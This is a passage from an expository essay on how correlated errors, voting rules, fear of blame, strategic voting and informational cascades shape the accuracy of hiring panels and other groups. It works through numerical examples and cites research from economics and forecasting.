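U is the factor all the hirers share, and V is each hirer's own random variation. Both have a standard normal distribution, so the score does too, and any two hirers' scores have a correlation of r, the **latent correlation**. About 20% of a standard normal distribution lies below −0.84, so a hirer with an error rate of 0.2 errs when the score is below that value.

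In a huge panel, the individual variations cancel out. They are equally likely to be positive or negative, so more than half of the hirers err exactly when the shared part, √r × U, is below −0.84. The panel's error rate is the probability of this:

error floor = P(U < −0.84/√r) = Φ(−0.84/√r)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At r = 0.3, −0.84/√r is −1.54, so the floor is about 6%. Adding more hirers cannot bring the majority's error rate below that. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proved that in this model the floor applies even to the best possible rule for combining the votes.

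The latent correlation r is the correlation between the hidden scores, and it is higher than the error correlation ρ because converting each score into a right or wrong verdict discards much of the information in it. For hirers with an error rate of 0.2, a latent correlation of 0.3 gives an error correlation of only about 0.16. An error correlation of 0.3 requires a latent correlation of about 0.51, and the floor is then about 12%, almost the same as with the beta distribution. Using the error correlation of 0.3 as r in the formula would give a floor half as high as the correct one.

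Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so researchers have to infer r. Turkmen and colleagues looked for the value that reproduces how often two members err on the same case. They also checked how many members err at once, which can't be determined from pairs alone. The normal model matched those counts well for twelve language models answering medical questions, but it would fit badly in a pool with a few candidates who deceive everybody.

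More accurate members can lower the floor a great deal. At a latent correlation of 0.3, cutting each hirer's error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the floor from 6% to 1%. The share of a single member's error rate that remains also varies widely with the correlation. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates that a majority vote among an unlimited number of AI agents, each right 80% of the time, would keep between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate across most of the correlations measured between models from different developers.

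### Combining probability forecasts

A hirer who says a candidate is 80% likely to succeed gives more information than one who just says yes. But if three hirers all say 80%, the right combined forecast may be much higher, depending on whether they used the same evidence.

Suppose that half of all candidates succeed, so the odds of success are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at the evidence. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so each hirer's evidence multiplies the odds by 4. If the three hirers have separate evidence that is independent among successful candidates and among unsuccessful ones, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If they all relied on the same evidence, it counts only once and the combined forecast stays at 80%. If two of them share their evidence and the third has separate evidence, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%.

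Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied the cases in between, where forecasters share some of their evidence. If the hirers receive equally strong signals with normally distributed errors, and any two errors have the same correlation, the right combined odds are the individual odds raised to the power of the effective number. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so with a correlation of 0.3, three such forecasts justify odds of 4 to the power of 1.875, or about 93%. With a correlation of 0.5, they justify 89%.

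A simple average of the three forecasts is 80% in every case. Some forecasters therefore push an average p towards 0 or 1, which they call **extremising**:

adjusted forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

An exponent a of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and a larger exponent makes it more extreme. For three forecasts of 80%, an exponent of 3 gives 98.5%.

Random error is a second reason to extremise. Suppose the evidence justifies odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, but half of the forecasters overestimate the odds by a factor of four and the rest underestimate them by the same factor. Their forecasts are 98.7% and 82.6%, which average only 91%. The average falls short, even if everyone has the same evidence, because a forecast can be at most 5 percentage points above 95% but can be much further below it.

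Research on averaged judgements supports the main argument. Broomell and Budescu cite a proof by Wallsten and Diederich (2001) that averaging more forecasts gives a better guide to whether a statement is true, if the forecasts are independent once the truth is known. An average of 70% from many such forecasters should therefore inspire more confidence than a single forecast of 70%. This improvement disappears if the forecasters share one underlying opinion and differ only through random error. Johnson and colleagues found that averaging partly correlated forecasts still helps, but that adding forecasts improves the average more slowly the more dependent they are. Ariely and colleagues confirmed these results with real judgements. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, moved its averages closer to 0% or 100% and found that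 this made them more accurate.

Extremising backfires when forecasters share more evidence than the exponent allows for. If three hirers have read the same misleading reference and each put a candidate's chance of success at 80%, raising their forecast to 98.5% adds confidence without adding information. If candidates with such forecasts succeed 80% of the time, the expected squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.19. An exponent that worked well for forecasters with different sources can therefore be too large for colleagues who work from the same file.

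The formula can also push a forecast in the wrong direction, because it treats 50% as the forecast with no evidence either way. Suppose that only 10% of candidates succeed and that three hirers with separate evidence each say 30%. All three are more optimistic than the base rate, and their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 86%. An exponent of 3 would lower the 30% forecast to 7%.

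## From 1985: fear of error and the voting rule

A panel whose members share many errors can't become very accurate, but it can still trade false hires against false rejections by changing its voting rule. Economists began to model this tradeoff in the 1980s to compare central planning with free markets.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz started from the fact that everyone errs, and argued that organisations make different errors because they combine their members' errors differently. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they compared two extreme cases. In a **hierarchy**, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, as when a proposal needs approval from everyone from a junior employee up to the chief executive. In a **polyarchy**, one approval is enough, as when any of three engineers may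 start work on a new idea. Someone who applies to three separate firms also faces a polyarchy, because one offer is enough.

Their model assumes that the reviewers are equally able and that they misjudge a given project independently of one another. Three independent hirers, each with an error rate of 0.2, are a simple case. The table compares them with hirers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, applying the beta distribution from the previous section separately to suitable and unsuitable candidates.

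| Voting rule | False hires, independent | False rejections, independent | False hires, ρ = 0.3 | False rejections, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must say yes (hierarchy) | 0.8% | 48.8% | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Majority decides | 10.4% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| One yes is enough (polyarchy) | 48.8% | 0.8% | 38.6% | 5.0% |

As in the earlier example with hard candidates, correlation makes a unanimous panel's false hires more common (here about six times as common) and its false rejections rarer. In a polyarchy, correlation has the opposite effects.

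The choice between a unanimity rule and a majority vote depends on how harmful each type of error is. Suppose half of all candidates are suitable. If errors are independent, replacing a majority vote with a unanimity rule prevents 9.6 false hires per 100 unsuitable candidates and adds 38.4 false rejections per 100 suitable ones. Unanimity is then better only if a false hire is more than four times as harmful as a false rejection. If errors are correlated at ρ = 0.3, the rule prevents 11.4 false hires and adds 22.2 false rejections, so it is better once a false hire is about twice as harmful. Correlation makes a unanimous panel less safe than the product of its members' error rates would imply, but it also makes a majority vote worse and reduces the number of good candidates the firm loses by requiring unanimity.

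Reviews also cost money. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) includes this cost when it looks for the best size for each kind of organisation and the best level of consensus for a committee. A hierarchy can stop at the first rejection and a polyarchy at the first approval. With three independent hirers and equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable candidates, each needs an average of 1.84 interviews per candidate, while a committee that always hears all its members needs three. If nine candidates in ten are unsuitable, the hierarchy needs only 1.36 and the polyarchy 2.32.

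Sah (1991) thought Moore and Shannon's method of building reliable circuits from unreliable relays was of little use to organisations, because perfect reliability requires infinitely many components and therefore infinite cost.

Hiring is further complicated because some of the people a firm hires will later choose their own colleagues. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised.

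### A test on mutual funds

The theory is hard to test because organisations seldom keep a record of the projects they turned down. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, avoided this problem by studying mutual funds, which must disclose their holdings every quarter. The later performance of the stocks a fund passed over is also public.

He examined 153,457 purchases by 609 US funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Descriptions by the research firm Morningstar showed whether a fund had one manager, several who each ran part of the portfolio, or several who decided together. A purchase counted as an error if the stock did worse over the next quarter than the average stock the fund had held in the last seven quarters. Passing over a stock that did better than that average was also an error.

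Csaszar weighted the errors by the size of the gains or losses and compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from the same universe. The table gives scores in standard deviations of the random portfolios. A score of 0 means the fund did as well as an average random portfolio, and a higher score means more error.

| Who decides | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Bad purchases (false hires) | Missed gains (false rejections) |
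|---|---|---|---|---|
| All managers together | 233 | 15.9 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| One manager | 324 | 15.3 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| Each manager separately | 52 | 26.1 | 0.28 | −0.28 |

The error scores fall in the order the theory predicts. Compared with funds whose managers had to agree, funds whose managers acted separately bought more stocks, made worse bad purchases and missed fewer gains, and all three differences were statistically significant. The differences between single managers and joint teams were too small to be significant. Even with controls for fund size, risk and type, the regressions explained no more than about 2% of the variation in either error, so a fund's structure does little to predict its errors. But the average differences weren't trivial. Csaszar estimated that lowering an error score by 0.15, roughly the gap in missed gains between separate managers and joint teams, would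 raise an annual return of 10% to 11.3%.

Two features of the design leave room for other explanations. When Morningstar named several managers but didn't describe how they coordinated, Csaszar assumed that they decided together. And because the random portfolios are the same size as the fund's own purchases, a fund that picks unusually volatile stocks will tend to have both larger losses and fewer missed gains. Managers who decide separately may just prefer such stocks. But this would also fit the theory, since a stock that divides opinion gets bought if one enthusiast can act alone and blocked if everyone must agree. A fund's structure had no significant effect on errors in selling, which managers described as largely automatic. This supports Csaszar's interpretation, because a voting rule should matter only where people deliberate.

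The two error scores add up to about zero for every structure, so no group of funds beat random selection overall. Missing a dollar of gains costs a fund as much as losing a dollar, so neither rule had an advantage. By contrast, Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes a study in which more egalitarian teams had higher returns and picked stocks better than hierarchical ones. That study compared how teams share power, not how many members must approve a purchase.

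Csaszar's paper also contains an example of how multiplication can go wrong. Two reviewers judge 100 projects, half of them bad. Each reviewer approves half of the good projects and half of the bad ones, and a project needs both approvals. Csaszar squares each reviewer's 25% chance of "accepting a bad project" and concludes that they will approve 6.25 bad projects on average. But the 25% already includes the one-half chance that the project is bad, so squaring it counts that chance twice. The correct number is 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5. This mistake is only in the illustration and doesn't affect the test.

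### Fear as a stricter threshold

So far, each hirer's two error rates have been fixed and only the voting rule has changed. But a hirer can also trade one error for the other by changing their **threshold**, which is how strong the evidence must be before they say yes. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off.

Suppose that each hirer gives every candidate a score. The scores of unsuitable candidates follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those of suitable candidates follow an identical curve with a mean of 1.68. A hirer who says yes to every score above t has these error rates:

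false hires = 1 − Φ(t)

false rejections = Φ(t − 1.68)

With the threshold t halfway between the means, at 0.84, the rates of false hires and false rejections are both 20%. A hirer who fears a bad hire might raise t to about 1.64, which cuts false hires to 5% but raises false rejections to about 48%. The hirer can still tell good candidates from bad ones as well as before, because the curves haven't moved.

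If all three hirers are this cautious and their errors are independent, the voting rule has these effects:

| Voting rule | False hires | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| All must say yes | 0.01% | 86% |
| Majority decides | 0.7% | 48% |
| One yes is enough | 14% | 11% |

A unanimity rule now compounds the hirers' caution, and the panel rejects 86% of suitable candidates. Even if only one member is frightened and the other two keep error rates of 20%, the panel rejects 67% of suitable candidates under unanimity, up from 48.8%. Under a majority rule, the figure rises from 10.4% to 19.5%.

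The bottom row also applies to three separate firms with one cautious hirer each. All three reject the same suitable applicant 11% of the time, even though their errors are independent. With thresholds of 0.84, this would happen only 0.8% of the time, or 1 in 125. If the cautious hirers' errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would happen about 22% of the time.

Correlation has an even larger effect on how often a cautious, unanimous panel hires unsuitable candidates. Multiplying the three members' 5% error rates gives a false-hire rate of 1 in 8,000, but at ρ = 0.3 the panel accepts about 1 in 120 unsuitable candidates. It still rejects 75% of suitable ones.

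If hirers know that all three must agree, each can instead lower the threshold to 0 and say yes to half of the unsuitable candidates and 95% of the suitable ones. With independent errors, the panel then hires 12.5% of the unsuitable candidates and rejects about 13% of the suitable ones, which is nearly as good as a majority vote at the original threshold. A unanimity rule therefore rejects far fewer suitable candidates when voters are lenient, but fear makes them stricter.

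### When caution pays

A high threshold isn't always a sign of fear. A bad hire can cost a firm wages, training and months of other people's time, and it may be hard to undo. For a single hirer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors, the best threshold is the score at which

(height of the suitable curve) / (height of the unsuitable curve) = (cost of a false hire × share unsuitable) / (cost of a false rejection × share suitable)

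At the cautious hirer's threshold, the ratio on the left is about 3.9. If half of all candidates are suitable, this threshold is best when a false hire is about four times as bad as a false rejection. It is also best when the two errors are equally bad but about four candidates in five are unsuitable. Csaszar mentions juries as a case where false positives matter more, and a well-funded research laboratory racing to be first as a case where missed opportunities matter more.

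The case against caution is that firms can't easily tell when they are being too cautious. Everyone can see a bad hire, and often who approved it. But when a firm wrongly rejects someone, that person goes to work elsewhere and nobody learns of the mistake.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, half of them suitable. One hirer with the original threshold hires 500 people, 20% of whom are unsuitable. One cautious hirer hires 283, of whom 9% are unsuitable. Three cautious hirers who must agree hire 68, and if their errors are independent, about 1 in 1,100 such hires is unsuitable. But the share of all candidates misjudged rises from 20% to 27% and then to 43%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. A manager who looked only at the people hired would think that selection had improved at each step.

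This makes it easier for a firm to learn that it has been too lenient than that it has been too cautious. After a few bad hires, it may add another interview or another person with a veto, but nothing comparable prompts it to remove one. Csaszar mentions that Procter & Gamble often reviewed new product proposals more than 40 times before they reached the chief executive, and that IBM once let any department veto a project started anywhere in the company. A good proposal with a 95% chance of passing each of 40 independent reviews would pass all of them only 13% of the time. To find out whether its threshold is too high, a firm would have to hire some of the people it would normally turn down, or follow their careers elsewhere.

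### Defensive decisions

A false hire can also harm the hirer more than the firm. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) reports on a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another for self-protection. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. Four in five reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive.

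These are self-reports from one organisation, and managers passed the survey invitation down to their subordinates. The researchers suspect the true figure is higher, because people tend to under-report such behaviour and managers with something to hide may not have forwarded the invitation. But a manager may also remember a disappointing compromise as defensive when it was reasonable at the time.

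Almost 300 managers gave an example. About 35% of the examples were about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager expected a better-qualified external applicant to do a better job than an internal one, but offered the internal applicant the post under pressure from above. Another kept a senior manager they expected to harm the team, because they didn't want a confrontation.

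Fear therefore doesn't always lead to a no. It pushes people towards whichever choice is easier to defend, which can mean hiring a weaker candidate, keeping a bad one, or taking a risk that everyone else is taking, since people who copy others are harder to blame.

Defensive decisions also differ from errors of judgement, because the manager has identified the better option and doesn't choose it. Caution does more damage when it depends on who might be blamed rather than on the candidate. A hirer with error rates of 20% might, to be safe, turn a quarter of their intended yeses into noes, whatever the strength of the evidence. False hires would fall from 20% to 15%, but false rejections would rise from 20% to 40%. Raising the threshold until false hires reached 15% would increase false rejections only to about 26%, because the extra noes would go to the candidates with the weakest evidence.

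Managers whose teams looked for the causes of failure instead of someone to blame reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31). Artinger and colleagues measured both at the same time, so their survey can't show which causes which. In *Defensive Decision Making* (2021), Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues questioned employees twice and concluded that job insecurity makes such decisions more likely and that psychological safety, the sense that one can admit mistakes without punishment, makes them less likely.

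An experiment provides stronger evidence about the cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave hypothetical scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. The managers made more defensive choices when psychological safety was low and the leader also lacked authenticity, but an authentic leader could make up for low safety. The researchers estimated that the organisation lost opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue through defensive decisions. They describe this as a first estimate, and any such figure requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

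### Jurors who vote against their own judgement

Fear makes people more likely to say no, but a unanimity rule can give them a reason to say yes more often. A vote matters only if it changes the outcome. When all three hirers must say yes, one hirer's vote changes the outcome only if the other two have already said yes.

Suppose half of all candidates are suitable, each of three hirers has an impression that is right 80% of the time, and both kinds of error are equally bad. One hirer has a poor impression of a candidate, and their vote counts only if the other two say yes. If those two vote honestly, each yes multiplies the odds that the candidate is suitable by 4, while the third hirer's poor impression divides them by 4. The odds start even, so they end at 4 to 1 in the candidate's favour, and the third hirer does better to ignore their own impression and say yes.

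Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed what happens when every juror reasons this way. They can't all say yes every time, because their votes would then contain no information and each juror would have reason to vote honestly again. In the equilibrium for the three hirers, each says yes after every good impression and after a share s of the poor ones. A suitable candidate gets a yes from each hirer with probability 0.8 + 0.2s, and an unsuitable one with probability 0.2 + 0.8s. The value of s must leave a hirer with a poor impression indifferent between yes and no, so the other two yeses must exactly balance that impression:

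[(0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s)]² = 4

The solution is s = 2/7, or about 29%. Each hirer then says yes to 3/7 of the unsuitable candidates, and all three do so for (3/7)³, or 7.9%. Under honest voting, the figure would be 0.8%.

| Panel size | | All must agree, honest votes | All must agree, strategic votes | Majority, honest votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | False hires | 0.8% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| | False rejections | 48.8% | 37.0% | 10.4% |
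| 5 | False hires | 0.03% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| | False rejections | 67.2% | 37.2% | 5.8% |
| 9 | False hires | 0.00005% | 13.2% | 2.0% |
| | False rejections | 86.6% | 37.2% | 2.0% |

When members vote strategically under a unanimity rule, false hires become more common as the panel grows, and with five or more members they are more common than under a majority rule. The paper's best-known result is the same effect in juries, where a unanimity rule meant to protect innocent defendants may convict more of them. A majority rule doesn't create the same incentive here, because a vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and a hirer can't infer from an even split which side is right.

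With nine hirers, multiplying the error rates of their impressions gives about 1 false hire per 2 million unsuitable candidates, whereas in the strategic equilibrium the group hires 13% of unsuitable candidates. Multiplication is still valid, because the votes are independent for each kind of candidate, but it has to use the rate at which each hirer wrongly votes yes. The voting rule has raised that rate from 20% to 80%.

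Strategic voting makes sense from the hirers' point of view, because three strategic hirers misjudge 22.4% of all candidates under the unanimity rule, while three honest ones misjudge 24.8%. The incentive also depends on how much they fear a false hire. If three hirers wanted to be 90% sure before hiring, they would vote honestly, because two yeses and a poor impression give odds of only 4 to 1, or 80%. With a fourth hirer, three yeses and a poor impression would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, and the incentive to ignore a poor impression would return.

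*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory with juries of three and six people, who decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion. Much as the theory predicted, a large share of jurors under unanimity voted to convict even when their own information suggested that the defendant was innocent. But contrary to the theory, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

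The researchers could explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction, while a mistaken vote to convict has no effect unless everyone else also votes to convict.

Later experiments also found strategic voting. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof than earlier work, and found strategic voting generally less common than Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Laboratory jurors, unlike real jurors, usually know exactly how reliable their information is. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) didn't tell participants how reliable their information was, and still found that they voted strategically.

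Real juries also talk before they vote, and if they can't agree, the result is a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added these features to the theory and identified general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity avoids wrong verdicts better than any other rule. Because a mistrial is possible, one vote can prevent a unanimous acquittal as well as a unanimous conviction, so a juror can't assume that everyone else thinks the defendant guilty.

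Discussion helps because jurors can pool what they know before voting. If the three hirers shared their impressions honestly and weighed both errors equally, they would all vote with the majority of those impressions, and their error rate would be 10.4% even under a unanimity rule. But people may not speak openly if one colleague can block the decision. In Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen said that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

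A firm that wants to keep a veto could separate it from an ordinary no. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, compared a standard unanimity rule with majority rule plus a right of veto, and found that the second worked better, as theory predicted. Under that rule, a hirer with mild doubts can vote no without blocking the candidate, and use the veto only for strong evidence. Their results also suggested that how an organiser presents the veto can change how voters use it, so a panel that treats every no as a veto may lose the advantage.

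## From 1990: copying others and the fear of being wrong alone

When hirers announce their verdicts one after another, later hirers can copy earlier ones. They may then err together even if each formed a separate impression of the candidate. Economists give two main reasons why a sensible person would copy others against their own evidence: a mistake harms their reputation less when others made it too, and other people's verdicts contain information.

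### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, set out the assumptions of their model:

- Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. The second sees the first one's decision but not the evidence behind it.
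- Each manager is either able or not, and neither the managers nor their employers know which.
- Able managers receive a useful signal about the investment, and the others receive pure noise. Good signals are equally common for both types, so a signal doesn't reveal its owner's ability.
- Two able managers always receive the same signal, so they are right or wrong together.
- Employers later learn how the investment turned out and reassess each manager's ability. The managers care only about this assessment.

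The result depends on the fourth assumption. If able managers always see the same signal, then when two managers disagree, at least one of them isn't able, and the outcome suggests which one. If both make the same mistake, they may both be able but unlucky.

Suppose that three quarters of hirers are able and misjudge the same 10% of candidates, while the rest toss a coin. A hirer's overall error rate is still 20% (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5). An employer who assumes that both hirers vote honestly starts out 75% sure that the second one is able, and ends up with these beliefs:

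| Outcome | Chance that the second hirer is able |
|---|---|
| Both right | 86% |
| Only the second right | 77% |
| Both wrong | 72% |
| Only the second wrong | 9% |

Suppose that suitable and unsuitable candidates are equally common, the first hirer says yes, and the second has a poor impression. The two impressions cancel out, so the candidate is as likely to be suitable as not. If the second hirer says no, the employer's belief will end up at 77% or 9%, an average of 43%, compared with 86% or 72%, an average of 79%, if the second hirer says yes. The second hirer therefore does better to copy the first.

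An employer who recognizes this learns nothing from the second hirer's yes and stays 75% sure. That is still much better for the hirer than the 43% they can expect from an honest no. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability. If a third hirer reasons the same way, all three repeat the first verdict, so they are all wrong on the same 20% of candidates under any voting rule.

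Scharfstein and Stein thought that this required able managers to make correlated errors. In the example, if able hirers' impressions were independent, the employer's belief that a hirer is able would be 84% after a right verdict and 37.5% after a wrong one, whatever the other hirer did. The second hirer would then have no reason to prefer yes to no. In their comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this indifference is a coincidence. If 60% of candidates are suitable, a candidate with one good and one poor impression is still 60% likely to be suitable, so a hirer who wants to look able says yes. But a firm that considers a false hire twice as harmful as a false rejection would want the hirer to say no.

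This fits the managers in the previous section who chose what was easiest to defend, but records of decisions seldom show whether fear was the cause. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible to tell intentional herding from "spurious" herding, in which people act alike only because they face the same problem with the same information. Experiments can help by changing the rewards, as in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*.

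### Copying without fear

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee showed that people may copy each other even if they care only about being right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch separately showed the same that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An **informational cascade** begins when someone's best choice is to follow earlier decisions whatever their own evidence suggests.

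Suppose three hirers judge a candidate in turn. Suitable and unsuitable candidates are equally common, and each hirer's impression is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. The first hirer follows their own impression. If the second hirer's impression contradicts the first verdict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume that a hirer with evenly balanced evidence follows their own impression. The first two hirers' errors are therefore independent.

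If those two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third hirer decides alone. But if both are yes, the odds are still 4 to 1 in the candidate's favour after a poor impression, as in the example of strategic voting, so the third hirer says yes regardless. All three then err whenever the first two do:

0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04

This is 1 in 25, five times the 1 in 125 for hirers who vote separately, because copying raises the last factor in the chain rule from 0.2 to 1.

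Copying lowers the third hirer's own error rate from 20% to 10.4%, because they in effect adopt the majority view of three impressions. It doesn't affect a majority vote of three, because the third vote matters only when the first two hirers disagree, and in that case the third doesn't copy. If the firm requires three yeses, however, copying raises false hires from 0.8% to 4% and lowers false rejections from 48.8% to 36%. It also makes a unanimous verdict less reliable, wrong 1 time in 17 instead of 1 in 65, because the verdict contains only two people's evidence.

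A fourth hirer who hears three yeses can work out that the third would have said yes anyway. That vote adds nothing, so the fourth hirer faces the same choice as the third and copies too, as does everyone after them. The cascade starts as soon as one verdict is two votes ahead. Each new pair of hirers after a tie is wrong together 4% of the time, right together 64% of the time, and split 32% of the time, which restores the tie. The chance that the wrong verdict eventually takes hold is therefore

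0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64) = 5.9%

| Hirers | Majority errs, separate votes | Majority errs, votes in turn | All err, separate votes | All err, votes in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 10.4% | 1 in 125 | 1 in 25 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.3% | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 25 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 1 in 1,953,125 | 1 in 25 |
| No limit | 0% | 5.9% | 0 | 1 in 25 |

However long the line is, the impressions of only about three hirers on average affect the outcome (2 / 0.68 = 2.9). Nine hirers who vote separately make a third as many errors as nine who vote in turn, although both groups have the same evidence.

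### What starts and stops a cascade

The result depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people in this position toss a coin. A second yes may then come from a hirer with a poor impression, so two yeses are weaker evidence, but still strong enough for the third hirer to copy. With these hirers, the wrong verdict would take hold 14.3% of the time. If each impression were wrong 45% of the time, that would rise to 43.4%, according to Bikhchandani and Sharma's figures. A long line would then be hardly better than one person.

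The order of the impressions also matters. If the first two hirers have good impressions and the next two have poor ones, all four say yes, but if the same four people speak in the opposite order, all four say no.

A slightly more accurate first hirer can make the whole line less accurate. Suppose the first hirer is right 81% of the time and everyone else 80%. Everyone after the first hirer then always copies them, so the line is wrong 19% of the time. If the first hirer is right only 79% of the time, the second relies on their own impression, and a long line is wrong about 9% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first. If seniority reflects accuracy, this is a reason for the most senior interviewer to speak last.

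Cascades are also easy to break. A hundred yeses in a row contain no more evidence than the first two, so one bad reference, as informative as a single hirer's impression, would make the next hirer follow their own impression again. Copying out of fear is different, because a hirer who is afraid to stand alone has more reason to conform as the number of yeses grows.

### How often people copy

In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants guessed in turn, each seeing a private clue and the earlier guesses. According to Huck and Oechssler's *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (1999), Anderson and Holt reported that their data supported the theory remarkably well.

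Huck and Oechssler designed another experiment to test whether people copy others because they work out the probabilities, as the theory says. They found little support for this, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the work with 227 people and found that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions.

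These results conflict less than they seem to. In the example of the three hirers, someone who just counts verdicts makes the same choices as someone who calculates the odds, so a cascade in a simple experiment doesn't show that people reason correctly. In more complicated tasks, the two methods can lead to different choices.

A hiring panel's joint error rate depends on how often its members copy, whatever their reasons. If the third hirer gives in to two contrary verdicts only half the time, all three err on 2.4% of candidates. Hirers who trust their own impressions too much make more errors themselves, but they give better information to those who speak later. Bikhchandani and Sharma make this point with investors who care about each other's returns as much as their own. The early investors would act on their own signals even when copying would serve them better. If the first nine hirers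 acted on their own impressions and everyone after them followed the majority, the later hirers would be wrong 2.0% of the time instead of 5.9%.

### When people exchange estimates

Some decisions call for a numerical estimate rather than a yes or no, and people can revise their estimates after seeing others'. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions over several rounds. Some saw no other answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw every answer. When people could see other answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. According to *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models this experiment, the group's error even increased.

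The abstract, which Bownds (2011) quotes in *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"*, mentions two further effects. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so the range would mislead an outsider. People also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

Other experiments found that people's estimates improve when they exchange them. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions and could revise their guesses twice. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that estimates improved by similar amounts whether people saw all the other answers or only their average.

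Part of the disagreement is about whose error to measure. Suppose three hirers estimate a candidate's yearly sales at 80, 100 and 150, and the true figure is 135. They compare estimates, and each moves halfway towards the average of 110, to 95, 105 and 130. The average individual error falls from 35 to 25, but the group's average estimate is still 110. The range of estimates also narrows and no longer includes the true figure. Individuals can therefore become more accurate without making the group's estimate more accurate, much as the third hirer benefited from copying without improving a majority vote.

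Sometimes the group's estimate does improve. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups and found that the outcome depended on how people's first guesses were spread out. If a few guesses are wildly too high, they raise the average, and giving one person extra influence in the discussion can bring it back down, because that person's guess is probably ordinary. If there are no such extremes, the extra influence makes the group less accurate.

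Most of the tasks in these experiments produced extreme guesses. A yes-or-no vote has none, since a hirer who is badly wrong still has only one vote, so the finding is little reason for a panel that votes to expect the same benefit. Even when the answer is a number, a group could instead take the median of separate estimates, which a few extreme guesses barely affect.

A larger experiment suggests that the kind of information people see also matters. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions from nearly 2,000 people. Crowds did worse when their members saw the crowd's current answer before giving their own than when they saw no one else's answers. Showing people the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident participants, made little difference. The crowd's current answer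 may be more harmful because it looks like the verdict of a whole crowd, even though many people in that crowd had seen an earlier version of it.

Simoiu and colleagues also describe a study by Asher Koriat in which discussion made groups more accurate on questions individuals usually got right and less accurate on questions they usually got wrong. Voting has the same effect in Condorcet's theory. Discussion could therefore strengthen the shared mistake about the hard fifth of candidates in the earlier example. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* similarly describes how biased crowds can end up agreeing on a value far from the truth.

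### Written verdicts before discussion

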